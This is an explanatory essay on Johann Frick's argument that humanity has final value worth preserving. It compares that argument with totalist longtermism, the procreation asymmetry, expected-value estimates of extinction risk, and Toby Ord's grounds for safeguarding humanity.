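# Johann Frick's argument for humanity's survival in longtermist and existential-risk ethics

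## Why does Frick think humanity should survive?

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) asks whether we have any moral reason to ensure that humanity survives, and if so, what that reason is. Moral philosophers give two main reasons why human extinction would be bad, beyond the deaths it would involve. The first is that future happy lives would never be lived, and the second is that humanity itself has value. Frick rejects the first and defends the second.

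The question is part of a wider debate about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could achieve. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermists hold that it is the most important one. A common argument for that conclusion relies on totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. If totalism is right, extinction would be an enormous loss because the future could contain so many happy people. Frick thinks we have moral reason to prevent extinction even though he does not think that extra happy people make the world better.

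The obvious reason extinction would be bad is that it would kill everyone. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and prematurely. The difference is that others will outlive them. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths it involves has to explain why that difference matters.

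People also have personal reasons to want humanity to continue. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, discusses several, such as writers wanting readers in later centuries and some people finding the thought of death easier to bear if something of theirs will last. Trisel thinks these hopes carry little weight because people can reach most of their goals within their own lifetimes. Even if he is wrong, these reasons depend on what living people gain from having successors, and they would no longer apply if living people stopped caring about having them.

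Jonathan Glover, in his 1977 book *Causing Death and Saving Lives*, described a case that removes both kinds of reason. In it, everyone now alive takes a drug that makes them infertile, but also so happy that they do not mind being childless. Nobody dies early, and after a century or so there are no people left. If it would be wrong for everyone to take the drug, the reason cannot be that it harms the living.

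Not everyone shares the intuition that human extinction would be bad. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) distinguishes antinatalists, who think it would be better if humans died out even if future people would have been happy; pronatalists, who think it would be worse; and people who are neutral about the extra lives. Frick fits awkwardly into these groups because he is neutral about the extra lives but shares the pronatalists' conviction that we should prevent extinction.

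### The Argument from Additional Lives

Frick calls the first answer the Argument from Additional Lives, and finds early versions of it in Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit. Its first premise is the value claim that adding happy lives to the world makes the world better. ("Happy" means "worth living" here, as it does throughout this literature, and Frick takes no stand on what makes a life worth living.) A history with more happy lives is therefore better than one with fewer. The second premise is a prediction that the longer humanity lasts, the more happy lives there will be. So it is better if humanity lasts longer. Since we have moral reason to make the world better, we have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

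The argument comes with the qualification "all else equal". A longer human history might, for example, greatly increase the suffering of other animals and so make the world worse on the whole. Frick sets that possibility aside, as do most of the argument's proponents. He disputes the first premise, that extra happy lives make the world better, but does not dispute the prediction. Totalists must accept that premise, but people who aren't totalists can accept it too.

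He rejects it because he holds what the Oxford philosopher John Broome named the intuition of neutrality: adding a person with a life worth living makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, illustrates the intuition with road safety. Safer roads save some people from an early death, and many of them go on to have children, so in time their descendants far outnumber them. If the descendants' well-being counted as a benefit, it would far exceed the benefit to the people saved. Yet economists leave the descendants out when they put a value on road safety, and Broome knew of no exception.

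Broome does not think that crowding explains our indifference to adding people. If the resources a newcomer uses outweighed the good in the newcomer's life, the same would on average be true of people already here, yet societies go to great lengths to keep those people alive. He concludes that we care about people's lives going well and have no natural interest in there being more people.

The intuition of neutrality covers only the new person's own well-being. A baby's effects on others, such as delighting her parents or straining the local water supply, still count. The intuition also has limits, since nobody is neutral about adding a life full of suffering, and some people think an extremely good life improves the world. Broome calls the range between these limits the neutral range, though it may have no upper limit.

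Broome shows that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". Suppose world A contains four people. World B contains the same four, just as well off, plus a fifth person at wellbeing level 6. World C is the same as B, except that the fifth person is at level 4. Suppose both levels are in the neutral range. If adding her leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then B and C are each as good as A, so they are as good as each other. But B is better than C, because the same five people exist in both, and B is better for one of them and worse for nobody.

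Frick therefore understands neutrality as parity, a relation that the philosopher Ruth Chang proposed. Two things are on a par when we can compare them and yet neither is better and they are not exactly equal either, as one might say of a great composer and a great painter. If two things are on a par, a small improvement to one of them need not make it the better of the two. So B and C can both be on a par with A even though B beats C. Broome rejects this kind of reading as well, on the ground that added people would then be able to cancel out real gains and losses, and Frick defends it against him. (Broome does not himself endorse the Argument from Additional Lives. He thinks that the arrival or absence of all those people must matter one way or the other, and inclines to the view that their absence would be bad, but he does not claim to know.)

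Frick thinks he can undermine the first premise if adding worthwhile lives is neutral in a large number of situations, even if not in all, and across a wide range of levels of well-being. He allows that this range may have an upper limit. He also allows that some people may make the world better through what they achieve rather than how well their lives go, and offers van Gogh and Kafka as possible examples. Someone who expects our descendants to live far better than we do could argue that many of their lives would be above the upper limit, and that their absence would be a loss even on Frick's view. Frick would have to reply that the limit is very high or that there isn't one.

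### Making promises and making people

Frick thinks the intuition of neutrality, which is about how good the world is, rests on a more basic pattern in our moral reasons, called the procreation asymmetry. Jan Narveson first discussed it in 1967, and Jeff McMahan later named it. Frick states it in two parts in his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). If a future person would foreseeably have a life not worth living, that is in itself a strong moral reason not to create them. If their life would be worth living, that is not in itself a moral reason to create them. Most people would condemn a couple who knowingly conceived a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but few think that a couple who could have had a happy child and chose not to did anything wrong.

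A matching claim about value is that creating a miserable life makes the world go worse, but creating a happy one does not make it go better. Frick argues that this claim is true because the claim about reasons is true. Consequentialists would instead explain the claim about reasons by the claim about value, since they hold that the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do.

Many people find it obvious that the misery in a possible life counts against creating it, while the happiness in a possible life doesn't count in favour. This asymmetry seems less obvious when they have to defend it, and totalists reject it, holding that happiness does count in favour. Frick thinks the puzzle comes from treating well-being as something to promote, so that more of it is always a gain, wherever it occurs. He proposes instead that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on those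 people's existence.

Frick models this on promises. Once you have promised to drive a friend to the airport, you have a reason to do it. The fact that you would keep a promise is no reason to make it, but knowing that you would break it is a reason not to. The requirement is "if you promise, keep your promise", and you can meet it either by keeping the promises you make or by making none.

Frick thinks creating people works the same way. The requirement is that if you create someone, their life should be worth living. Having a happy child and having no child meet this requirement equally well, while having a child whose life is wretched violates it. This single conditional reason explains both halves of the asymmetry without counting happiness for less than misery.

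Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, develops the parallel with promising further. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise his account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. A reader unconvinced by the comparison with promises could still accept the asymmetry, which is much more intuitive than any theory of it. Rejecting the asymmetry may also lead to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If extra happy lives make things better, then enough lives that are barely worth living might outweigh a fall in the well-being of a population in which everyone was very well off.

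None of this makes Frick indifferent to how well future people live. In *On the survival of humanity* he compares two outcomes, using the symbol Ω for a person who never exists:

P = (5, 3, Ω)
Q = (5, Ω, 5)

Two people exist in each of two possible outcomes, P and Q. One person exists in both, with a well-being of 5. The other person in P has a well-being of 3, while in Q a different person exists instead, with a well-being of 5. Frick counts Q as better, although it is better for nobody, because the people in Q fare better than the people in P. The value of well-being depends on someone existing to enjoy it, but not on who that person is. So we can have reason to leave a liveable planet to whoever comes after us, even if our choices also determine who that will be.

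The asymmetry gives us no grounds to object to Glover's case, in which nobody comes after us. There are no future people whose lives go badly, and the people who take the drug are delighted with it.

### The Argument from Final Value

Frick's own answer is the Argument from Final Value. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not for its usefulness. Following Christine Korsgaard, Frick distinguishes this from the value a thing has in isolation from everything else. For example, a grandmother's wedding ring may matter for its own sake because of its history, although an identical ring from a shop would not.

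Frick's first premise is that humanity has final value. Mogensen summarises the grounds as humanity's unique intellectual, affective and ethical capacities. We can reason, love, make and enjoy art, and ask how we ought to treat one another. Frick asks readers to grant the premise without proof, and refers those who want a defence to the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston, who argued that species, including ours, have intrinsic value. This is a lot to ask, and the argument has no force for anyone who rejects the premise. But many people who have never heard of population ethics would accept it, and it implies nothing about how many people there should be.

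The second premise concerns how to respond properly to something of value, and Frick draws on two philosophers for it. Samuel Scheffler, writing in 2007 about immigration and culture, argued that it is hard to make sense of a person who claims to value things but generally sees no reason to sustain or preserve them. If someone said they treasured an old orchard, then watched without concern as bulldozers arrived, you would doubt that they had ever treasured it.

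The other is G. A. Cohen. Frick cites a paper on conservatism that Cohen circulated in 2004, and *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) sets out the later form of the position. Cohen, who was on the political left, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something of greater value could replace them. He objected that the usual way of thinking treats valuable things only as vehicles for value, so that we should always welcome exchanging them for slightly better ones. If we value a painting as the particular thing it is, we have a reason to keep it that does not apply to creating a better one.

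Together, the two premises imply that we have reason to care about humanity's continued existence and to help sustain it. Frick needs only the claim that when a thing of final value can last, wanting it to last is part of valuing it properly. This is less than Cohen offers, since the argument so far does not require Frick to say that we should keep humanity even if something better could replace it.

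Frick links valuing something to preserving it only for things that can last, since Korsgaard pointed out to him that the link does not hold for everything. Someone who wanted a concert to go on for ever, for example, would have misunderstood what was good about it. Frick suggests that we should savour fleeting things like concerts and cherish things that can survive for a long time with adequate care, such as persons, species and languages. Humanity is plainly one of the things that can survive, whatever exactly its survival would consist in.

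Somebody who loves Welsh has reason to want there to be Welsh speakers in a hundred years, and they will have to be people not yet born. It does not follow that each additional speaker makes the world better, or that the aim is to have as many as possible. Similarly, Frick can want there to be future people because of the value of what they would carry on, without thinking that the world needs more happy lives. This is how he reconciles the procreation asymmetry with a concern for humanity's survival.

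### White rhinos and jazz

James Lenman (2002) had already questioned this sort of reasoning in *On becoming extinct*, arguing that it does not matter from an impersonal standpoint whether humanity dies out sooner or later. Trisel reports that Lenman did think the timing matters from a "generation-centered" perspective, because people have an interest in having successors. Frick wants an impersonal reason, so he has to deal with two of Lenman's examples.

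The first concerns white rhinos. If it is good that there are white rhinos, it does not follow that more would always be better, and hardly anyone believes that the savannah should hold as many as possible. But if we do not want more rhinos at any one time, why should we want more of them over time? A longer future for the species just means more rhinos, spread over more years.

Frick argues that wanting a species to survive is different from wanting more animals. He thinks we should care about the "ongoing instantiation" of a valuable form of life, not the number of its instances. A stable population of a few thousand rhinos keeps that form of life going, and a population twice as large would not do this twice as well. Mogensen sees it as a merit of this view that it explains why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but do not want the planet to hold the largest population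 it can support.

Lenman's second example is jazz. Jazz is a fine thing, but nobody regrets that there wasn't any in the sixteenth century. Why, then, should we regret the absence of human beings from some future century?

If we value something, we have reason to sustain it once it exists, but this is not a reason to wish it had existed for as much of history as possible. Nobody in the sixteenth century had reason to sustain jazz, because there was no jazz yet. Similarly, we may dread a friend's death without ever having wished that she had been born twenty years earlier. Frick can therefore say that it would be a serious matter to let humanity disappear now, even though it would have been no tragedy if human beings had appeared a hundred thousand years later than they did.

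This is a good reply if one already thinks of valuing as a kind of care for existing things. A critic who thinks of value as something to promote will find the difference between past and future absences arbitrary, and Frick has no neutral argument to persuade them otherwise. The two replies do show that his position is coherent and distinct from the Argument from Additional Lives, which implies that an earlier start for humanity would have been better, other things equal, because it would have meant more happy lives.

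### How much Frick claims

Frick sets out to answer whether there are any moral reasons to ensure humanity's survival. In the first note to the article, he writes that he will not take a stand on how weighty these reasons are or on what exactly they are reasons to do, since he thinks the question of whether they exist comes first. So he does not say how much the present generation should give up to lower the risk of extinction, or how the claims of people who are ill or hungry today compare with the need to lower that risk. Nor does he tell anyone to have children, and humanity can survive without any one person's children if everyone else is having them.

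Frick defends a pro tanto reason to keep humanity going, which other considerations can outweigh. One of these comes from the first half of the asymmetry, which is part of his own view of procreation. If we could foresee that our descendants' lives would not be worth living, we would have a strong reason not to create them, and Frick accepts that this can defeat the reason to keep humanity going. Humanity's final value does not justify creating people who will live in misery so that the species survives.

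## How much support does it give to longtermist priorities?

Frick leaves open how strong our reason to keep humanity going is, but it would have to be very strong for longtermists to put lowering extinction risk ahead of helping people alive now. They usually argue that it is strong because so many people could live in the future. Frick can't use that argument because he is neutral about adding extra lives.

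### Astronomical stakes

The longtermist reasoning goes back to a comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and another that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the 99% war and extinction was much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for a very long time.

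In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the value of reducing extinction risk. If humanity stays on Earth for another billion years, with a steady population of one billion and an average lifespan of a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation (the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). Bostrom describes this as "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives".

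The multiplication is right, but Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds the claim misleading because all 10¹⁶ people will live only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long would require an extinction risk of about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. The calculation should therefore use the number of future lives we can expect if we escape the present danger, after allowing for the risk of extinction in later centuries.

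*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) does use an expected number of future lives. Its main estimate is 10²⁴, its low estimate is 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Greaves and MacAskill apply these estimates to the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for large asteroids near Earth, which had cost $71 million by 2012. They calculate that each $100 spent reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. That buys 500 million additional lives on the main estimate, 500 on the low one and 0.05 on the restricted one. Each additional life costs 20 cents on the low estimate and $2,000 on the restricted one, compared with about $4,000 to save a life with mosquito nets in malarial regions.

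Thorstad says that Greaves and MacAskill put the cost at fourteen cents per life saved, but on their main estimate it is a tiny fraction of a cent. Dividing the full $71 million by 500 million lives gives fourteen cents, so he may have overlooked that the 500 million lives are for each $100 spent.

The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden dispute the priority of preventing extinction even on totalist terms, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad). Parfit's comparison assumes that the population would recover from anything short of extinction, but in most standard economic models of fertility it may not. In such models, if a war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital, wages would stay the same, each person would have as many children as before, and the population would remain at half of what it would have been. Preventing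 that war would save half of all future lives, so extinction would no longer be far worse than every other catastrophe. Frick can still treat extinction as special, because humanity would survive the war, even at half the size.

### A one-in-a-million programme

Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million, and we can expect 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity survives. Totalists credit the programme with ten billion expected lives, while someone who counts only the 8 billion people alive now credits it with 8,000.

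At $4,000 a life, mosquito nets would save 8,000 people for $32 million. So if we count only present people, the programme is a better buy than nets if it costs less than $32 million. For a totalist who ignores the nets' own long-run effects, it would be a better buy at any price up to $40 trillion.

On Frick's view, the programme is worth more than 8,000 lives because it also reduces the risk of losing humanity itself. Let F be how bad that loss would be, apart from the deaths, measured in present deaths. The programme is then worth 8,000 lives plus a millionth of F. This common scale only serves to compare the views. Frick gives no number for F, and his argument does not require one to exist.

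The scale does show how his view differs from totalism. If we learned the future would contain 10²⁴ people instead of 10¹⁶, the totalist's figure would be a hundred million times larger, while F would stay the same. If losing humanity were as bad as another 8 billion deaths, the programme would be worth 16,000 lives. If it were a thousand times worse than that, the programme would be worth about 8 million lives, still less than a thousandth of the totalist's figure for 10¹⁶ people.

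Parfit's 99% war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction adds another 80 million deaths plus F. Frick can therefore explain why those last deaths matter far out of proportion to their number. Parfit also believed that the step from the 99% war to extinction is bigger than the step from peace to the 99% war. But on this scale that is true only if F is more than about 7.8 billion, and Frick's argument doesn't establish whether it is.

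For expensive programmes, F would have to be much larger. At Greaves and MacAskill's rates, Spaceguard is as cost-effective as mosquito nets only if extinction is as bad as 50 trillion deaths, about 6,000 times the present population. This leaves out the people an asteroid might kill without wiping out humanity, and counting them would lower the figure. The Argument from Final Value does not show that humanity's final value is that great, though someone might think it is. If a programme can cut a large risk cheaply, the lives of present people may justify it without Frick's argument.

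### Does a longer future count for more?

F may not depend on how many people there will be, but it could depend on how long humanity lasts. Frick writes of ensuring that humanity survives "for as long as possible", which suggests that a longer future is better. Yet he denies that we have reason to want humanity to be maximally extended across time. The two remarks are consistent if, as with jazz, our reason to prolong a valuable thing arises only once it exists. We can't tell from them how much more a million years of survival would matter than a thousand.

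Mogensen sees no objection in principle to ranking outcomes partly by how long valuable things last. F can be read in at least three ways. On a flat reading, F is the same however long humanity lasts after escaping the danger. On a linear reading, every further century counts equally. On a diminishing reading, each further century adds something, but less than the one before.

Greaves and MacAskill give rough figures for humanity's future on Earth, in the Solar System and across the Milky Way. The table shows the value of each future as a multiple of the value of staying on Earth. The values for the diminishing reading are based on the purely illustrative assumption that each tenfold increase in the future's length adds the same amount of value. Those in the last column are based on the assumption that average well-being is the same in all three futures.

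| Humanity's future | Flat | Diminishing | Linear | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 million years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solar System, 10 billion years | 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 10¹³ |
| Milky Way, 10 trillion years | 1 | 2.75 | 10 million | 10²² |

Most of the growth in the last column comes from larger populations, which Frick gives no weight on any of the three readings unless greater numbers make humanity harder to wipe out. So even on the linear reading, most of the totalist's reason to settle the galaxy disappears. We still have a reason to spread out so that no single disaster can kill everyone. On the flat reading, that protection is the only reason F gives us to settle space.

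On the linear reading, whether the stakes of near-term extinction risk are astronomical depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value and the same risk of extinction. He is discussing the value of the future in general, but the model fits a linear F equally well. If the risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of survival on average, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then worth 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century.

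If the risk is only 2% per century, surviving this century is worth fifty centuries on average. But lowering this century's risk by a tenth cuts it by only 0.2 percentage points, and 0.2% of fifty centuries is again a tenth of a century. In this model, even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than one century on average. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the one-in-a-million programme gains about four hours on average.

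The result changes if humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. If the risk fell to one in a million per century from the next century on, the same programme would gain about a hundred years. Thorstad calls the claim that risk will fall this way the time of perils hypothesis, and he doubts that the evidence for it is good. Anyone who uses duration to draw longtermist conclusions from Frick's argument would have to defend both this hypothesis and the linear reading.

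The linear reading also fits poorly with the rest of Frick's view. It treats centuries of human existence as something to accumulate, much as totalists treat happy lives, and he thinks that is the wrong way to value a species. On the flat reading, duration counts for nothing. But humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so it is hard to see why later extinction would be better than earlier extinction.

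That leaves the diminishing reading, which seems closest to what Frick says, though he doesn't state it. It raises the question of when to start counting. If we count from the origin of our species over 200,000 years ago, we have less reason to prevent extinction than our distant ancestors had, and our descendants will have less still. That seems wrong. If each generation counts from its own time, every generation will think the next few centuries matter most. Frick could probably accept this, because his argument is about how people should treat something valuable that exists in their own time. Each generation would then have a reason to look after humanity while it is in their care, and near-term risks would come first.

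### Who cites Frick, and for what

Philosophers writing about longtermism cite *On the survival of humanity* for two purposes. Mogensen uses it, together with Cohen's work, as a reason to prevent extinction. Thorstad cites it, alongside Jan Narveson's work, as a defence of neutrality, which he lists among the assumptions that "cut against the importance of creating happy people". He thinks neutrality may hold even if the number of possible future people is astronomical.

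Both uses are fair to the article, but each draws on only half of it. A reader who knew Frick only from Thorstad's citation could easily think he didn't care whether humanity survived.

Thorstad grants totalism for the sake of argument, rather than relying on neutrality, and attacks the longtermists' calculations. One of his examples is a $250 billion biosecurity programme. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated in one of their models that it would cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved, but they ignored the chance that something else would wipe out humanity anyway. Assuming a total extinction risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets between $12,500 and $625,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. So totalists too may have to give up some of their astronomical figures.

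Katie Steele, a philosopher at the Australian National University, doubts that neutrality offers much protection from longtermism. In *Neutrality About Creating Good Lives*, Steele (2022) agrees that neutrality rules out the totalist claim that enough extra future lives can outweigh any loss to people living now. But in the abstract of her talk (Institute for Futures Studies, 2022), she warns that neutrality still allows future lives to offset such a loss, an effect Broome calls greedy neutrality.

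Suppose a government lets living standards collapse to pay for a project that will lead to many more good lives in later centuries. If adding those lives is neutral, they do not make the outcome better than leaving things as they were. But they may stop it from being worse, since the outcome with the extra people can be on a par with the one without them. We could then no longer make the obvious objection that the project makes the outcome worse. Steele concludes that the best way to resist longtermist demands is to challenge the empirical assumptions behind them. Her warning applies to Frick, who does not think a defender of neutrality has to deny that added lives can offset a loss in this way.

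Frick's view gives more support to the longtermist aim of making the future better for whoever lives in it. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a separate way of influencing the far future, alongside preventing extinction. Frick agrees that it matters how well future people fare, whoever they turn out to be. If 10¹⁶ people are going to live whatever we do, a small improvement in each of their lives adds up to an enormous gain, and neutrality does not reduce that gain. His asymmetry also gives us strong reason to prevent lives that are not worth living. A longtermist who gave up totalism for Frick's view would therefore have less reason to fill the galaxy with people, and might well put improving the lives of future generations ahead of small reductions in the risk of extinction.

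## How does Frick's view fit with Toby Ord's case for safeguarding humanity?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives five grounds for protecting humanity, drawn from the present, the future, the past, humanity's character and its place in the universe. His case therefore does not rest on totalism alone, and one of the five grounds includes an idea very close to Frick's.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole range of futures still open to us. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a totalitarian world state that nobody could ever overthrow. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six.

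### Ord's five grounds

The present ground is the simplest. A nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic that wiped us out would cut short about seven billion lives, many of them through hunger, burns or disease. Ord thinks we need no moral theory to see why we should prevent that. He accepts that humanity could in principle end without pain or early death if people stopped having children, and then this ground would not apply. Glover's case is of that kind, and Frick's argument is most needed there.

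Of Ord's reasons for safeguarding humanity, the one that moves him most is our potential future. Humanity could last a million centuries, so most of the people who will ever live, and most of what they will achieve in art, science and justice, probably lie ahead. He argues that distance in time matters no more than distance in space. He would worry just as much about his wife if she fell ill at a conference in Kenya as if she fell ill at home in Oxford. Frick could agree, but Ord's wife exists wherever she is, so the comparison leaves open whether we have reason to bring extra people into existence.

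Ord is also wary of arguments that depend on huge numbers. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020), he said that he had always found the argument that multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by 10³⁰ future people "a bit like a trick". He wanted to show that many other principles lead to the same concern.

In his argument from the past, Ord draws on Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Some 10,000 generations built what we have inherited, and we cannot repay them. When Ord became a father and apologised to his parents for being unable to repay them, they told him that children instead pass on what they were given. If humanity ended now, we would abandon projects that earlier generations entrusted to us. We would also lose any chance to make amends for humanity's past wrongs, such as genocide and the ruin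 of ecosystems.

Ord's other two grounds are less familiar. The first treats humanity as a single agent with a character. Ord compares it to an adolescent, newly strong and with most of life ahead, who rushes into danger without thinking about the future. On this view, a civilisation that neglects existential risk shows a lack of prudence and patience. The second is that we may be alone in the universe. If there are no other moral agents, our extinction would end all moral action and leave nobody to protect the rest of life on Earth.

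### Protecting and cherishing

Ord comes closest to Frick when he discusses our past as a reason to safeguard humanity. He mentions that some philosophers think the right way to treat valuable things is to protect and cherish them instead of promoting them. Many of us feel this way about cultural traditions, for instance when we hear that an indigenous language is dying out. People who value humanity in this way may not be much moved by the loss of what might have been, but they can still be horrified by the thought of ruined temples and of poetry lost in every language.

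Ord does not name these philosophers in the main text of the chapter. Cohen and Scheffler both made similar arguments before Frick did, so the resemblance doesn't show that Ord took the idea from him.

Ord's examples are mostly things that people have made, whereas Frick is talking about humanity itself. A sealed archive could preserve the poems after everyone had died, but it wouldn't address Frick's concern. Both philosophers stress our capacity for moral thought, but Ord's cosmic ground would lose much of its force if astronomers discovered a wiser species near a distant star, while on Frick's view humanity would be as valuable as before. Ord also stresses that humanity could save other species, which will otherwise all die when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, but final value is separate from that kind of usefulness.

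The largest difference is that Ord cares most about what humanity could become, while Frick cares most about something that already exists. Suppose we made an irreversible choice that kept humanity on Earth for a million years, living about as well as people do now and never achieving much more. Ord could call this an existential catastrophe, because we would have lost most of our potential. The Argument from Final Value gives us little reason to regret the choice, since humanity would still exist and people would live good lives.

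### Does population ethics matter in practice?

Ord recognizes that on some views in population ethics, the interests of future generations give us no reason to prevent extinction. He thinks these views implausible, partly because it is hard to explain on them why it would matter if we ruined the environment for our descendants. That objection doesn't work against Frick, who thinks an outcome is better when the people in it fare better, whoever they are. Ord is also suspicious of any theory on which it makes no difference whether humanity dies out or flourishes for billions of years. On Frick's theory it does make a difference, even though the theory is neutral about extra lives.

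Ord then argues that the dispute makes little practical difference. He thinks that on nearly every plausible view, we still have strong reason to protect later generations from catastrophes that leave survivors, such as an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Most threats of extinction are also threats of collapse. So even someone who is neutral about extra lives should want to prevent a nuclear war that might kill everyone, because it might instead leave survivors whose descendants would live in a ruined world for ever.

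Michael Aird agrees with Ord that existential risk should be a priority, but doubts this step. One of his three replies in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* is that if extra lives don't count, the loss from a collapse is only the difference between how well people would live after it and how well a similar number would have lived without it. That is far less than the value of everything humanity might have achieved, and may not be enough to put existential risk ahead of causes where success is easier to predict, such as near-term animal welfare.

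Another reply concerns the procreation asymmetry. Aird guesses that most people in a collapsed world would have lives that are neutral or somewhat good, so someone who objects only to creating bad lives might see nothing wrong with many such futures. They would do better to concentrate on preventing futures full of suffering. Aird also doubts that threats of extinction and threats of irrevocable collapse overlap as much as Ord supposes. He thinks that after a collapse, humanity might well either recover fully or die out within a few thousand years. Irrevocable collapse would then be rare, and few threats of extinction would also be threats of irrevocable collapse.

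The reply about the asymmetry affects Frick less than it affects some others. He can count a collapse as a loss because people would live worse after it, even if their lives were still worth living. The other two replies would damage his position more if he had to rely on Ord's argument, but he doesn't, because he has a reason to prevent extinction itself, whether or not the same threat could also cause a collapse.

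This matters most for a disaster that would either kill everyone or leave survivors who soon rebuild. In that case, Frick's argument gives a person who is neutral about extra lives a reason to worry about extinction beyond the deaths and suffering involved, while Ord's does not. But Frick leaves open how strong that reason is, so his argument doesn't answer Aird's point about the size of the stakes.

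### Agreement without equal stakes

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people need to accept only one of his arguments to have reasons to care about protecting the future. He may be right, but how much they should care depends on which argument they accept, because Ord acknowledges that his five grounds point to stakes of different sizes and kinds. Only the total view makes the stakes grow in proportion to the number of future lives. A debt to our ancestors wouldn't double if our descendants settled a second galaxy, and neither would humanity's final value.

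Agreement on the direction is enough for some purposes. Ord notes that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. As a first step, he suggests that the world should spend more on protecting its future than on ice cream. If the risks are anywhere near as high as he thinks, someone could accept this suggestion on the present ground alone. To show that existential risk should come before global poverty, he would need to say much more about weight.

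Philosophers reach the same conclusion from very different starting points. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener argues that Christian morality also makes reducing existential risk extremely important, though for different reasons than those of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. But a reviewer of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions how far the agreement extends. Many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and if we deflect an asteroid, we become in a way responsible for the miserable lives that follow as well as the happy ones. This may weaken the case for deflecting it. Some defenders of the asymmetry also think a peaceful extinction would be good, because it would prevent many miserable lives and the loss of happy ones would not count against it. The reviewer expects wider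 agreement on preventing a permanent dystopia.

Ord responds to such disagreements partly by arguing that we should account for our uncertainty when we act. If we protect humanity and turn out to have had little duty to do so, we will have wasted some resources, but if we fail to protect it and the duty was real, we can never correct the mistake. Our descendants will also know more than we do about whether humanity's future is worth having. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that survival can close off options too, since humanity might become trapped in a terrible future with no way to end it.

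How much the total view should count under moral uncertainty depends on the method. Mogensen describes the leading proposal, which is to multiply the value each theory gives an outcome by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results. Suppose we are 99% confident in Frick's view and 1% confident in the total view. The total view's ten billion expected lives for the one-in-a-million programme would still contribute 100 million to the sum, and would probably determine the outcome. Aird mentions that some people regard this sort of dominance as fanaticism.

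The sum makes sense only if the theories measure value in a common unit. Frick supplies no such unit, and on his view some outcomes are merely on a par. Mogensen says that combining theories becomes much more controversial in such cases. Ord, William MacAskill and Krister Bykvist developed one method, which rescales the theories so that each has the same spread of values across the available options. In a choice between two options, the same amount is then at stake on every theory. If we could put Frick's view into numbers, and it ranked mosquito nets above the programme, our 99% confidence in it would decide the choice in favour of nets.

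Mogensen also thinks uncertainty tends to make us more pessimistic about the value of humanity's future. On some theories, an extra life improves the world only if its well-being is above a positive threshold, while totalism sets the threshold at zero. Someone who divides their confidence equally between totalism and a threshold of 10 will act roughly as if the threshold were 5, and so will count some worthwhile lives as making things worse. Mogensen knows of no plausible theory with a negative threshold that would balance this, apart from those that judge a population by its average well-being. Frick's argument has the opposite effect, because even a little confidence in humanity's final value adds something to the case for survival, unless we take equally seriously the idea that humanity's existence is bad for its own sake.

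### What has to survive?

Frick does not think it is enough for members of our species to go on existing. At the end of *On the survival of humanity* he imagines human beings continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch with no idea that anyone came before it. The species survives, but he writes that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". These generations lack much the same thing that Ord values in Burke's partnership of the generations. Frick does not say exactly what humanity's survival consists in, and he leaves open whether posthuman successors would count.

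Ord is more definite. He talks about humanity because we are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and he would include any new moral agents we create. In the podcast he spoke of "humanity or our rightful heirs", who might be digital beings. They would count if they could fulfil our potential, but successors whose existence had very little value would not. Ord thinks later generations should make this choice, and make it carefully.

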